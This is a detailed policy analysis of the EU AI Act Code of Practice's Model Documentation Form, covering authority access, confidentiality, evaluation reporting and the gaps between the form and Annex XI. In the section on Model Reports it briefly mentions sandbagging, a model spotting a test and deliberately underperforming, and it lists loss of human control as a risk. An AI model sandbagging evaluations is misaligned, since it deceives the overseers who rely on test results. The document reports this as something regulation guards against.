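Suppose a software firm uses another company's model to build a tool for screening CVs, which is a high-risk use under the Act. The Portuguese market surveillance authority suspects that the tool breaks the rules and questions the firm, but the firm has only the answers meant for downstream providers. If the authority has made all appropriate efforts and still cannot get the information about the model that it needs to complete its investigation, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then supply the relevant information without delay, and within 30 days.

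The AI Office decides what is relevant. Article 75 does not refer to the form or its columns, so the AI Office could probably, in law, pass on an exact figure that the form marks for the AI Office only, or leave out an answer ticked for national authorities. In the Portuguese case, the provider's description of its measures against bias would be more clearly relevant than the number of hardware days. If the AI Office does not already hold the documentation, it has to obtain it from the provider within the same 30 days.

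The Code also cites Article 88(2), which is broader. It lets market surveillance authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers where this is necessary and proportionate for the authorities' own tasks, even if the system under investigation is not high-risk.

National authorities will have fewer cases of this kind than originally planned, because the Digital Omnibus put the AI Office in charge of most systems whose maker also made the model. National authorities still oversee the exceptions, which include systems related to regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

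The same law postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Until December 2027, the Portuguese authority has no high-risk obligations to enforce against the maker of the CV tool, so it has little reason to use Article 75(3). National authorities will probably make little use of their column in the form before then.

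Some authorities might not have been ready anyway. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cite delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. By March 2026, more than seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance. That count comes from a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank, cited in Gao Ya's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

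The delay gives model providers no extra time. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, noted that postponing the high-risk rules would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over model providers under Articles 91 to 93. The AI Office can already request the answers intended for national authorities. The transition period for older models will also have ended by December 2027, so a national authority should then be able to obtain documentation for any model outside the open-source exemption.

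### Confidentiality

Article 78 requires authorities that receive a provider's answers to protect its trade secrets and intellectual property, including source code. They must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. A signatory may therefore have to keep an old version of its documentation years after the AI Office has deleted its copy.

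The Commission and member states may still share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. They may also exchange information and issue warnings among themselves. Article 78 does not protect trade secrets in cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include exercising press freedom and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

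The confidentiality rules are less clear for downstream providers. In March, the form's header applied Article 78 to information shared with any of the three recipients, but the final header mentions only the AI Office and national authorities. The introductory note by Oliver and Bommasani still states that all recipients must respect confidentiality. Article 53(7) of the Act supports this, since it extends Article 78 to any information obtained under Article 53. Downstream providers therefore probably still have a duty of confidentiality, although a cautious model provider would also put a confidentiality clause in its contracts.

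Further safeguards apply if the AI Office moves from collecting information to formal proceedings. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers access to the file and protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission limited the regulation to model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to a fine, so it does not govern ordinary documentation requests.

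### The first formal requests

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent requests titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler considers them less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described some of the Commission's questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release.

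Virkkunen did not name the companies but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission sent no request to others because it had been in close dialogue with them in the preceding months.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to Virkkunen, these developers had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal enquiries about copyright.

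None of the security subjects she listed is a field on the form. The copyright questions are closer to the form's contents, which include how a provider obtained the rights to data from third parties. Her account does not show whether the AI Office also requested completed forms.

According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine for not responding only if it also fails to answer the second. Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries the risk of a fine from the start, since even the first request must include a warning about such fines.

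## Evaluation and testing: what the form asks and what it leaves to the Model Report

The final form has no field for evaluation methods or results. A provider can complete all 36 fields without stating how well its model performs on any task, how often it gives false answers or whether anyone has tried to elicit dangerous behaviour from it. Providers of models with systemic risk report such findings under the Code's Safety and Security Chapter. The Code does not require providers of other models to record them in any document.

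The form does cover the data that providers use for testing. Developers commonly divide their data into three sets: training data to adjust the model's parameters, validation data to compare settings during development, and testing data, kept out of training, to measure how well the model performs.

### Where testing data appears

The data part of Oliver and Bommasani's final form is headed "Information on the data used for training, testing, and validation". Six of its eight fields can contain facts about testing, as can one entry in the part on distribution and licences.

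| Entry | What it can contain about testing | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Data type | Ticks for text, images, audio, video or other data | All three |
| Data provenance | Ticks for the kinds of source | All three |
| How data was obtained and selected | How the provider collected, chose and annotated the testing data | AI Office and national authorities |
| Number of data points | Size of the testing set, separate from the other two sets | AI Office (two significant figures); national authorities (one) |
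| Scope and main characteristics | Subjects, regions, languages and types of data | AI Office and national authorities |
| Data curation methodologies | Cleaning and other processing | All three |
| Additional assets | Evaluation code, if the provider makes it available | AI Office and downstream providers |

The tick-boxes do not separate the three sets. If a provider trained a model on crawled web pages and tested it on exam questions bought from a publisher, it would tick the boxes for web crawling and for private datasets from third parties. A reader could not tell from the ticks which source was used for which purpose. It is also debatable whether the provenance boxes cover testing data at all. The part's heading suggests that they do, but their definitions come from a template for summarising training content. The free-text fields on obtaining, describing and curating data are clearer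 because their instructions expressly mention testing data.

The form does not define testing data, which can mean at least two things for a language model. It can be ordinary text that the developer held back from training to measure how well the model predicts the next word, or it can be a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. One provider could report a billion tokens of held-back text and another could report 5,000 benchmark questions, and both answers would fit the instructions.

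The field on bias covers methods of dealing with bias in the training data, not test results. A provider could describe how it balanced its sources without stating whether the finished model treats male and female job applicants differently.

### What the entries reveal about capabilities

The size of a test set helps a reader judge how precise a score is. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

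√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80%, this gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points on 1,000 questions and about 8 points on 100. An official could use a completed form to calculate a score's margin of error, but would have to get the score from somewhere else. The calculation fails if the provider counts its testing data in tokens or gives one combined count for several tests.

The entry on scope is more useful, mainly because it can reveal possible gaps in testing. If the testing data covers only English, French and German, an authority investigating a product sold in Portugal has good reason to ask whether the provider ever tested the model in Portuguese. If the entry does include Portuguese, the authority still does not know how well the model performed. Downstream providers do not receive this entry, so a Portuguese software firm could not use its own copy of the form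 to check whether Portuguese was missing.

High scores also mean little if the test questions were in the training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. A provider could explain in the curation field how it removed such overlaps, but the field's examples are filtering out advertisements, splitting text into tokens and creating variants by translating text into another language and back. A provider that followed these examples closely would have no reason to mention overlaps with test questions.

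Evaluation code could help a downstream provider more than any of these descriptions, because with the code, the test questions and access to the model, it could rerun the tests itself. But the form covers only code that the model provider has chosen to make available.

### How the results entry disappeared

The early drafts included test results in the documentation for all general-purpose models. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office Publishes a First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) lists "testing processes and results" among the contents of the technical documentation in the November 2024 draft. William Fry's *European AI Office Publishes Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, another law firm's summary, also mentions testing procedures and results. Neither firm presents them as an extra duty for models with systemic risk. Those models had a separate documentation measure, Measure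 21, in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

The last row of the documentation table in December's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covered the testing process and its results. It required "a description of all tests and test results" for every model subject to the documentation duty, which only the authorities could receive. Developers run tests throughout training, so the requirement, read literally, would have covered a lot of routine work. The row cited Article 53(1)(a) as its legal basis, while every other row cited one of the Act's annexes.

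The December draft covered the additional documents for models with systemic risk in Commitment 20, but its cross-references did not quite match. Commitment 1 pointed to Measure 20.2 for everything in Section 2 of Annex XI, but the evaluation results were in Measure 20.1, while Measure 20.2 covered the Model Reports and the system architecture. The drafters acknowledged they might have "double counted in places or missed something" and asked for corrections.

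The row on test results for all models was gone by March 2025, when the form replaced the table. Instead, Oliver and Bommasani put four free-text fields at the end of the form, all of them only for models with systemic risk:

- **Evaluation:** the provider's evaluation strategies, with criteria, metrics, results and the method of identifying the model's limitations.
- **Adversarial testing:** measures for internal or external testing in which people deliberately try to make the model fail or cause harm, also known as red teaming.
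- **Model adaptations:** measures for adapting the model, including fine-tuning and alignment (training it to behave as its developer intends).
- **System architecture:** how the software components fit together.

Providers had to complete the fields on evaluation, adversarial testing and adaptations only if the Model Report did not already contain the information. The field on system architecture had no such exception. None of these four fields had a recommended length, although most of the form's other descriptive fields did. The final form in July omitted all four.

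The March form therefore had no place for the evaluation results of models without systemic risk either. The important change for these models came between December and March, and the July deletion affected only models with systemic risk.

The final form requires providers to describe their testing data in more detail than the March draft did, but it still doesn't require them to report their results on that data. In the March draft, only the instructions for the field on the number of data points mentioned testing data. The scope and curation fields and the tick-box labels referred to training data. The final July text added testing and validation data to the free-text fields and dropped the word "training" from the labels.

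The drafters' introductory notes in March and July do not explain why they removed the December row. Industry pressure is a possible cause, but there is little evidence for it. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that the documentation was too detailed. Its examples included departures from standard architecture, individual training steps and the computation used to run a model, but not test results. More likely, the drafters limited the form to items in the annexes, which would have excluded the one row with no basis in them. The July deletion is easier to understand, because three of the four fields already deferred to the Model Report.

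### Annex XI, Section 2 and Measure 10.1

Section 2 of Annex XI has three points. Point 1 requires a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results, point 2 covers adversarial testing and model adaptations, and point 3 covers system architecture. The four fields in the March draft followed this wording closely. According to Oliver and Bommasani's final recitals, Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security Chapter now covers all of Section 2.

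Alexander Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website by one of the Code's vice-chairs, reproduces that chapter. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, their evaluations under the chapter, and their safety mitigations. The table compares these items with the annex.

| Annex XI, Section 2 | March 2025 form | Measure 10.1 |
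|---|---|---|
| Evaluation strategies and results | Field on evaluation | Evaluations under the chapter, with strategies and results |
| Adversarial testing | Field on adversarial testing | No separate item, but the chapter treats red teaming as a kind of evaluation |
| Model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning | Field on adaptations | Only adaptations that serve as safety mitigations |
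| System architecture | Field on system architecture | How the model is integrated into AI systems, as far as the signatory knows |

Measure 10.1 does not fully match point 1 of the annex. The measure covers only evaluations under the chapter, whose glossary defines a model evaluation as a technique for assessing systemic risk. If a provider tests whether its most advanced model can help with biological weapons and how well it translates Finnish, it has to document the first test under Measure 10.1, but probably not the second. Point 1 has no such limit, so the provider could follow the measure exactly and still omit results that the Act arguably requires.

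There is a similar gap for fine-tuning. Measure 10.1 requires a detailed description of training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, because this counts as a safety mitigation, but it does not clearly apply to fine-tuning that makes the model better at writing software. The form's field on the training process would cover that work, but only as part of a "general description", and the annex requires a detailed one.

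Signatories provide the Measure 10.1 documentation to the AI Office on request and keep it for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The measure does not mention national authorities, which would have to request the documentation through the AI Office, as they do with the form.

Because the form and Measure 10.1 are in different chapters, a company can sign up to one without the other. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so under the Code it has committed to documenting its risk evaluations but not to recording the information listed in the form.

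### Evaluations in the Model Report

The Model Report is a separate document in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. Signatories send it without waiting for a request, normally by the time the model goes on the market, and may redact it only where national security law requires them to.

The Safety and Security Chapter names four risks that every such signatory must assess:

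- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers
- loss of human control over a model

Signatories also look for other systemic risks. They must use at least state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The chapter's examples include benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it.

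Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the signatory describes the tasks, the scoring and how it ran the test. Where applicable, it also compares the scores with human performance and across model versions and test settings.

The report must also describe elicitation, the technical work of bringing out a model's full abilities during a test, which can greatly change the result. A hypothetical model might solve 20% of a set of hacking exercises with one attempt and no tools, and 60% when it can run code and try ten times. If the provider reported only the lower figure, the AI Office could badly underestimate the danger. Signatories' elicitation must therefore match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and the tools the model is likely to have in real use. Signatories must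 also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms.

To help the AI Office interpret the scores, signatories attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples illustrate the tasks and the kinds of answer the model gave, but five are too few to check the scoring. Five samples would include at least one wrongly scored output about 67% of the time if the provider had wrongly scored 20% of the outputs, and about 10% of the time if it had wrongly scored 2%. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

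The chapter also requires test results to be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. One way to show accuracy is to keep test data out of the training data, a precaution that the form's examples on data curation don't mention. Evaluation teams need suitable expertise, computing resources and time, and the chapter considers 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

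Signatories include any available reports from outside evaluators. If no independent evaluator took part, they must justify this. They also describe the access and resources that internal and external testers had. A team with three days and a heavily restricted version of a model could easily miss an ability that another team would find in a month.

Some exceptions weaken the Model Report. Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps may provide less detail. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the reasons for releasing the model and any major changes in the risk landscape, but it need not include the detailed evaluation results. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office receives those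 results.

A signatory must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, except in cases such as when the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed. Each update includes a changelog, which the form does not have.

### Free-form reports and comparability

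Model Reports contain far more about evaluations than any field on the form could, but they are hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from an AI policy research organisation, found that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological-risk evaluations. In GovAI's view, this makes it harder to tell whether a provider has assessed the risks adequately.

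The uplift a study reports depends on its comparison group. In a hypothetical example, two providers each find that 45% of novices complete a laboratory-planning task with a model's help. The first provider compares them with novices who can search the internet, 30% of whom succeed, and reports an uplift of 15 percentage points. The second gives its comparison group no internet access. Only 10% of that group succeed, so it reports an uplift of 35 points. The choice of comparison group could explain the whole difference, even though the second model looks more than twice as dangerous.

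Both providers could satisfy Measure 7.3 by describing their methods fully. The AI Office would see that the baselines differed, but it could not calculate what the second provider would have found if everyone had had internet access.

GovAI recommends a standardised format for reporting biological uplift. Such a format could have fixed entries for the participants' expertise, the comparison group's resources, the time allowed and the safeguards in force. The AI Office could then quickly see which results are comparable. But a format alone would not make the numbers equivalent. For example, the Model Documentation Form has a fixed field for the number of data points, but one provider can answer in tokens and another in documents.

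Scores would be properly comparable only if providers ran the same test or the AI Office ran it for them. The Office has begun to prepare for this. SecureBio (2026) announced that the Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a consortium that includes GovAI. GovAI therefore probably knows the subject well, but it probably also has a professional interest in more work of this kind.

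Testing methods improve quickly, so a fixed common test could become too easy or miss a new danger. The industry paper on the December draft argued that overly prescriptive commitments would lock in safety practices that are still evolving. This objection applies more strongly to a compulsory test than to a standard reporting format, because a provider can adopt a better test and still report its baseline and time limits in the same way.

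GovAI identified other problems that a better format would not solve. Evaluations have focused on the version of a model that ordinary customers use, and have less consistently covered trusted access programmes, which give selected users different access. The chapter already requires a Model Report to describe a model's versions and how their risks and safeguards differ, so the AI Office has a basis for asking about these programmes. GovAI also found limited visibility into how providers monitor and respond to new biological-risk findings. It made nine recommendations, some of which would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

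GovAI's finding concerns biological risks, and evaluations of cyberattacks or manipulation may be easier or harder to compare. The AI Office may also be able to compare more than outside researchers can, because it receives the full reports. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

### The gap for models without systemic risk

Neither the Model Report nor Measure 10.1 applies to ordinary general-purpose models, but Article 53(1)(a) also covers these models unless the open-source exemption applies. That article refers to "the results of its evaluation", while Section 1 of Annex XI mentions testing data but no results, so lawyers can read these provisions in two ways.

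On the broad reading, every provider covered by the article must document its evaluation results. The article's wording supports this, since it includes the results in the documentation and requires the annex's items "at a minimum", so the annex does not set an upper limit. The December table evidently follows this reading, since it cites the article as sufficient authority for the row on test results. A slide by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) also lists evaluation results among the general duties of all providers, but it only paraphrases the article and does not discuss the conflict with the annex.

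On the narrow reading, the annex determines what the article's general wording requires for each class of model. The lawmakers put evaluation results in Section 2, which applies only to models with systemic risk. If every provider had to document its results, there would have been less need to list them there. Section 1 also scales its requirements to a model's size and risk profile, which is consistent with a lighter duty for ordinary models.

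The final Code follows the narrow reading. Oliver and Bommasani's recitals describe the documentation duties for all providers as "namely those concerning" Section 1 of Annex XI and Annex XII. The European Commission's web page presents the form as a way to document the information needed for compliance. The Commission and the AI Board also found the Code adequate without a results field, an endorsement that matters in practice but does not settle the legal question.

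The text better supports the broad reading, which gives both provisions an effect. Ordinary providers would document their results, and providers of models with systemic risk would also describe their strategies, criteria and metrics in detail. Under the narrow reading, the express mention of results would have no effect for most of the models the article covers.

Even so, the broad reading would not guarantee useful information. Article 53 does not expressly require providers to evaluate their models, as Article 55 does for models with systemic risk, and it does not name any tests. A provider could document a single measurement of how well its model predicts text and argue that this was the result of its evaluation. A provider that had run no tests would be in a weaker position, because Article 53 seems to presuppose some evaluation.

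A signatory that leaves its evaluation results out of the Model Documentation does not breach Measure 1.1, which covers only the information on the form. It may still have to provide them later if the AI Office or a downstream provider requests further information under Measure 1.2. A non-signatory cannot rely on the Code's omission of these results in the same way, so it has more reason to document them from the start.

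This would take most developers little effort, since they test their models anyway. They could attach a few pages to the form listing the model version, date, tests, settings and scores. *TechOps* (2025), a set of documentation templates for the AI Act, includes a model template with an evaluation section for such results, which a developer can complete without knowing every system that will use the model. The section allows various metrics, so two developers could still report scores from different tests.

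## What the form adds to Annex XI and what it leaves out

Annex XI of the AI Act lists what a model's technical documentation must contain. Section 1 applies to every provider outside the open-source exemption and has eleven lettered items under two numbered points. Its opening sentence requires "at least" these items, but only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

The table compares the final form with the list in the EU AI Act's Annex XI. "Restates" means the form covers an item without going further. "Adds" means the form also requires something the item doesn't mention. "Falls short" means at least one authority could receive less than the item requires.

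| Point | What the annex requires | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description of the model, including items (a) to (f) | Adds | Proof of authenticity; model dependencies |
| 1(a) | Intended tasks; type and nature of the AI systems that can contain the model | Falls short | Provider may list only unsuitable uses and systems |
| 1(b) | Acceptable use policies | Restates | Link, copy or statement that none exists |
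| 1(c) | Date of release; methods of distribution | Adds | Separate EU date; level of access |
| 1(d) | Architecture; number of parameters | Falls short | National authorities receive only a size band |
| 1(e) | Modality and format of inputs and outputs | Adds; falls short | Maximum input size for the AI Office; no entry for format |
| 1(f) | Licence | Adds | List of other released assets |
| 2 | Detailed description of the elements in point 1, and relevant information on development, including items (a) to (e) | Falls short | Only a "general description" of the architecture |
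| 2(a) | Technical means of integration, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools | Falls short | Tick for downstream providers only |
| 2(b) | Design of the model and training process: methods, key choices with reasons and assumptions, optimisation goal, relevance of parameters | Restates | Very similar wording |
| 2(c) | Training, testing and validation data: type, provenance, curation, number of data points, scope and characteristics; how the provider obtained and selected the data; measures to detect unsuitable sources and biases | Adds; falls short | Rights to third-party data; named kinds of unsuitable data; rounder figures for national authorities |
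| 2(d) | Computing resources for training, training time and other relevant details | Falls short | Rounder figures for national authorities |
| 2(e) | Known or estimated energy consumption, if necessary based on computing resources | Restates | Training energy; computation for inference |

Unlike the annex, the form doesn't vary with the model's size or risk. A company with a 2-billion-parameter model has the same 36 fields to complete as one with a 2-trillion-parameter model, although it can write shorter answers. The drafters had considered varying the requirements. The survey on the December 2024 draft included a question about whether the documentation should differ by type of model or size of business. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that promotes the public domain, has put the survey online with its own answers.

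### The additions

Annex XI has no counterpart to the form's item on proof of authenticity. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which gave a legal basis for every row of its documentation table, based this one on the words "general description" in point 1 of the annex. Those words hardly imply a file hash, so the item is new. It also demands little, because providers supply only the evidence they have. For a model that runs on the provider's servers, the second draft's example of evidence was a security certificate, while the final form's is a web address. A certificate helps confirm who runs a server and an address shows only where to find it, but neither proves which model is producing the answers.

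The model dependencies field is also new. Oliver and Bommasani introduced it in March 2025; it was not in the December table. The annex doesn't mention base models, but it requires relevant information on a model's development. Documentation for a fine-tuned model would make little sense without the name of the original, so a careful provider following only the annex would probably include that name.

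The form adds a separate EU release date, while the annex refers to a single date of release without specifying where. If a company released a model in the United States in June 2025 and in the EU that September, only the EU date would show that the model didn't qualify for the transition period for models on the market before 2 August 2025. The December draft went further and included a release date for every distribution channel.

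The list of additional assets is new, since the annex mentions only the model's licence. Providers describe how to obtain each asset and state its licence. Compiling the list takes some work but reveals no secrets, because it covers only what the provider already makes available.

The entry on rights to third-party data goes slightly beyond the annex, which requires providers to document how they obtained and selected their data. A provider might satisfy the annex by stating that it bought the data from a broker. The form also requires it to explain how it acquired the right to use the data, for example through a licence, unless its public training summary already does so. A lawyer could argue that the annex implies this requirement, since how a company obtains data includes its legal basis for doing so.

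The final form requires less information about user data than both earlier drafts did. It no longer requires a provider that trained its model on such data to name the products and services involved. Under the drafts, a company with an email service and a search engine would have had to disclose which of them supplied the data.

Annex XI covers measures to detect unsuitable data sources but doesn't define "unsuitable". The form gives illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data leading to unlawful processing as examples. These mostly explain the annex, under which a provider that screens its data for child abuse images would have to describe this anyway. But they also make gaps easier to notice. If a provider describes only how it removed spam, an official will see that it has not mentioned abuse images.

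The final wording of this field is closer to the annex than the March wording. In March, the fields covered methods to "address" harmful content and personal data, while the final field covers methods to "detect" unsuitable sources. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* had objected that the Act refers only to detecting such sources. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent that unsigned paper to the economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). The field on bias kept "address", although the annex refers only to detecting biases, so a provider also has to describe any steps it took to reduce them.

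Microsoft also wanted to remove the amount of computation used for inference and the description of how providers generate synthetic data. Oliver and Bommasani kept both in the final form.

### The shortfalls

The form falls short of Annex XI most clearly on the technical means of integration. Annex XI lists them among the information for authorities, but the form ticks them only for downstream providers. The effect is small, because a signatory has to record the information anyway and could not refuse an authority's request for it just because the tick is missing.

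The less precise figures that the form gives national authorities are harder to reconcile with the Act. Article 53 names the AI Office and the national authorities together, and Annex XI has a single list for both. That list requires the "number of parameters", which a range of 100 to 500 billion does not provide. The best defence is the rule that authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, but that rule limits individual requests and doesn't set a lower standard of documentation for national authorities.

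Point 2 of the annex requires a detailed description of the model's elements, including its architecture. The form recommends 20 words for the architecture and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example, which would describe most current language models. A separate field on the model's design has a recommended length of 100 words and is meant to give only "basic insight". A provider can write more, and for a small model with a standard design, a short answer may be appropriate to its size and risk. For a large model with an unusual design, 120 words would probably be too few for a detailed description. Providers of models with systemic risk must describe the architecture in detail under the Safety and Security Chapter, so this gap mainly affects large models without systemic risk.

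The other two shortfalls are minor. The annex requires both the type and format of inputs and outputs, but the form covers only types, such as text and images, and the maximum size of each. It has no entry for image file formats, for example. The annex also requires the tasks a model "is intended to perform", but the form lets a provider list restricted or prohibited uses instead.

### What the December 2024 draft required

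The December draft's table would have required much more than the final form does. The table below lists the main items the drafters later removed or reduced, apart from test results, and the point of Annex XI they had cited for each.

| December 2024 item | Point cited | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten essential elements of an acceptable use policy | 1(b) | Gone by March |
| Types of high-risk AI system that can contain the model | 1(a) | By March, a general list of suitable or unsuitable systems |
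| Parameters active during inference | 1(d) | Gone by March |
| Departures from standard architecture | 1(d) | In March, only for models with systemic risk; gone by July |
| Names and operators of web crawlers, collection periods and treatment of robots.txt | 2(c) | Gone by March |
| Organisations managing data workers, with the workers' number and location | 2(c) | By March, only the methods and resources used for annotation |
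| Collection period for each method of acquiring data | 2(c) | Gone by March |
| Share of the data from each source | 2(c) | Gone by March |
| Measures concerning copyrighted material in the data | 2(c) | Gone by March |
| Number and type of chips used for training | 2(d) | By March, chip-days for each type of chip |
| Owner and location of the hardware | 2(e) | Gone by March |
| Energy mix and emissions | 2(e) | Gone by March |

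An engineer can partly reconstruct two of these items, the number of chips and the number of active parameters, from the final form. The form's sample answer on training time gives 90 days and 6 × 10^5 chip-days, which implies about 6,700 chips if all ran throughout. The number of active parameters matters for mixture-of-experts models. If a model has 500 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, putting the total into the European Commission's formula for training compute would give a result 12.5 times too high. The authorities can estimate the number of active parameters from the computation used for inference.

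Emissions also depend on where the electricity came from. Training that used 3,400 megawatt-hours would cause about 170 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 50 kilograms per megawatt-hour, and about 2,400 tonnes on a grid that emits 700. An official who knows neither the location nor the energy mix can't tell which figure is closer.

The crawler items would have helped officials investigate whether a provider had respected website owners' wishes. A crawler normally gives each site a name, and owners use a file called robots.txt to state which pages it may visit. With the crawler's name and the dates of collection, an official could have compared a provider's account with a newspaper's server records. The newspaper would not have received the names, because the December table reserved them for authorities. The March draft's copyright section included a separate commitment by providers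 to take reasonable measures so that affected rightsholders could obtain information about crawlers. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes this commitment and calls it milder than the public disclosure it replaced.

### Arguments over the dropped items

Model providers objected to many of the December items. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper by unnamed companies, describes the documentation requirements as "far beyond the legal text". Google's German subsidiary sent it to the ministry for digital affairs and transport on 25 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025).

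The companies regarded exact parameter counts, departures from standard architecture and details of each training step as trade secrets. They proposed size bands instead of exact counts, and the final form uses bands for every recipient except the AI Office. They thought there were no agreed methods for reporting hardware ownership, location, energy costs and emissions, and that revealing data centre locations could create security risks. They also thought the requirements on human-created data were probably not feasible.

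One weakness of the trade secrets argument is that most of the disputed items would have gone only to authorities, which have a legal duty of confidentiality. The security argument is reasonable for the address of a data centre but much less so for emissions, because a provider can report a total in tonnes without revealing where it trained the model. The lack of agreed methods is a better objection to emissions figures, but it also applies to energy consumption, which the annex expressly requires providers to report.

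Microsoft made several of the same objections in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which its German subsidiary had sent to the economics ministry two weeks earlier. The two papers share whole sentences, so they are not independent evidence of how widely the industry held these views.

Trade associations disagreed in their comments on the Code as a whole. CCIA Europe (2024), which represents technology companies, warned that the December draft would jeopardise trade secrets. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA Europe's senior policy manager, Boniface de Champris, still saw serious issues in the March draft. He considered the final Code overly prescriptive and beyond the Act's scope, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The German digital association Bitkom wrote in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen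 an KI-Anbieter* (2025) that the final Code was simpler than the first drafts and closer to the legal text, which made it easier for companies to apply.

Civil society groups and some developers thought the drafters had cut too much. CAIDP wrote that the March draft "dramatically limits transparency requirements". Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, called the transparency commitments "severely diminished" in *EU AI Act* (2025), an article on its website. One of its complaints was that only authorities would receive information on energy, personal data and evaluations, but this was already true of the December table.

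The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit organisation that contributed to all three rounds of feedback, still wanted some of the missing items after the final Code appeared. The ODI's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* recommends naming the organisations that curate and annotate datasets and giving details of the human work involved. It welcomes the final form's references to annotation and synthetic data but criticises the open text boxes, which allow answers with very little detail. The ODI would prefer specific criteria for each description and a machine-readable format, so that regulators could compare answers easily. The December items on data workers were specific in this way, because a provider can't give the number and location of workers in a general statement.

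The ODI links the possible weakening of the Code to the last round of drafting, when the drafters dealt mainly with model providers. That round can't explain most of the cuts to the documentation, because the drafters had already made them by March. It could explain later cuts, such as the removal from the documentation of the products and services that supplied user data.

The drafters did not explain individual deletions. In December, they had added a short purpose to most rows, such as showing the environmental costs of training or how providers source new human-created data. In the opening statement of the March draft (European Commission, *Commitments Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), they wrote that they had focused mainly on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the Code and adding essential details. The December survey invited participants to rate every row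 of the table and identify unnecessary costs, but the AI Office promised to keep the answers confidential, so outsiders can't count how many people opposed each item.

Industry pressure probably contributed to the cuts, since the drafters removed or reduced most of the items that the joint paper criticised. They may also have decided to stay closer to the annex, though not strictly, since they kept proof of authenticity and added model dependencies. The items beyond the annex that they kept take providers little work to compile and reveal few secrets, while those they dropped would have taken more work or revealed more about suppliers and infrastructure.

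### Whether the Code may ask for more than the Act

The words "at a minimum" in Article 53 allow documentation to go beyond the annex, but they do not specify who may decide what else it should contain.

eco, a German internet industry association, argued in its comments on the March draft that the Code must not contain any requirement beyond the Act. In its view, the Act is already a democratically agreed balance of interests, so any additions should go through a legislative procedure.

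COMMUNIA took the opposite position, arguing that Article 56 of the Act, which provides for codes of practice, allows extra commitments as long as they contribute to the Act's proper application. It said the drafters at first shared this view and included several such commitments in the first two drafts. COMMUNIA was writing about the publication of copyright information, but the same reasoning would support asking for the name of a base model, because the name helps an authority understand who trained what.

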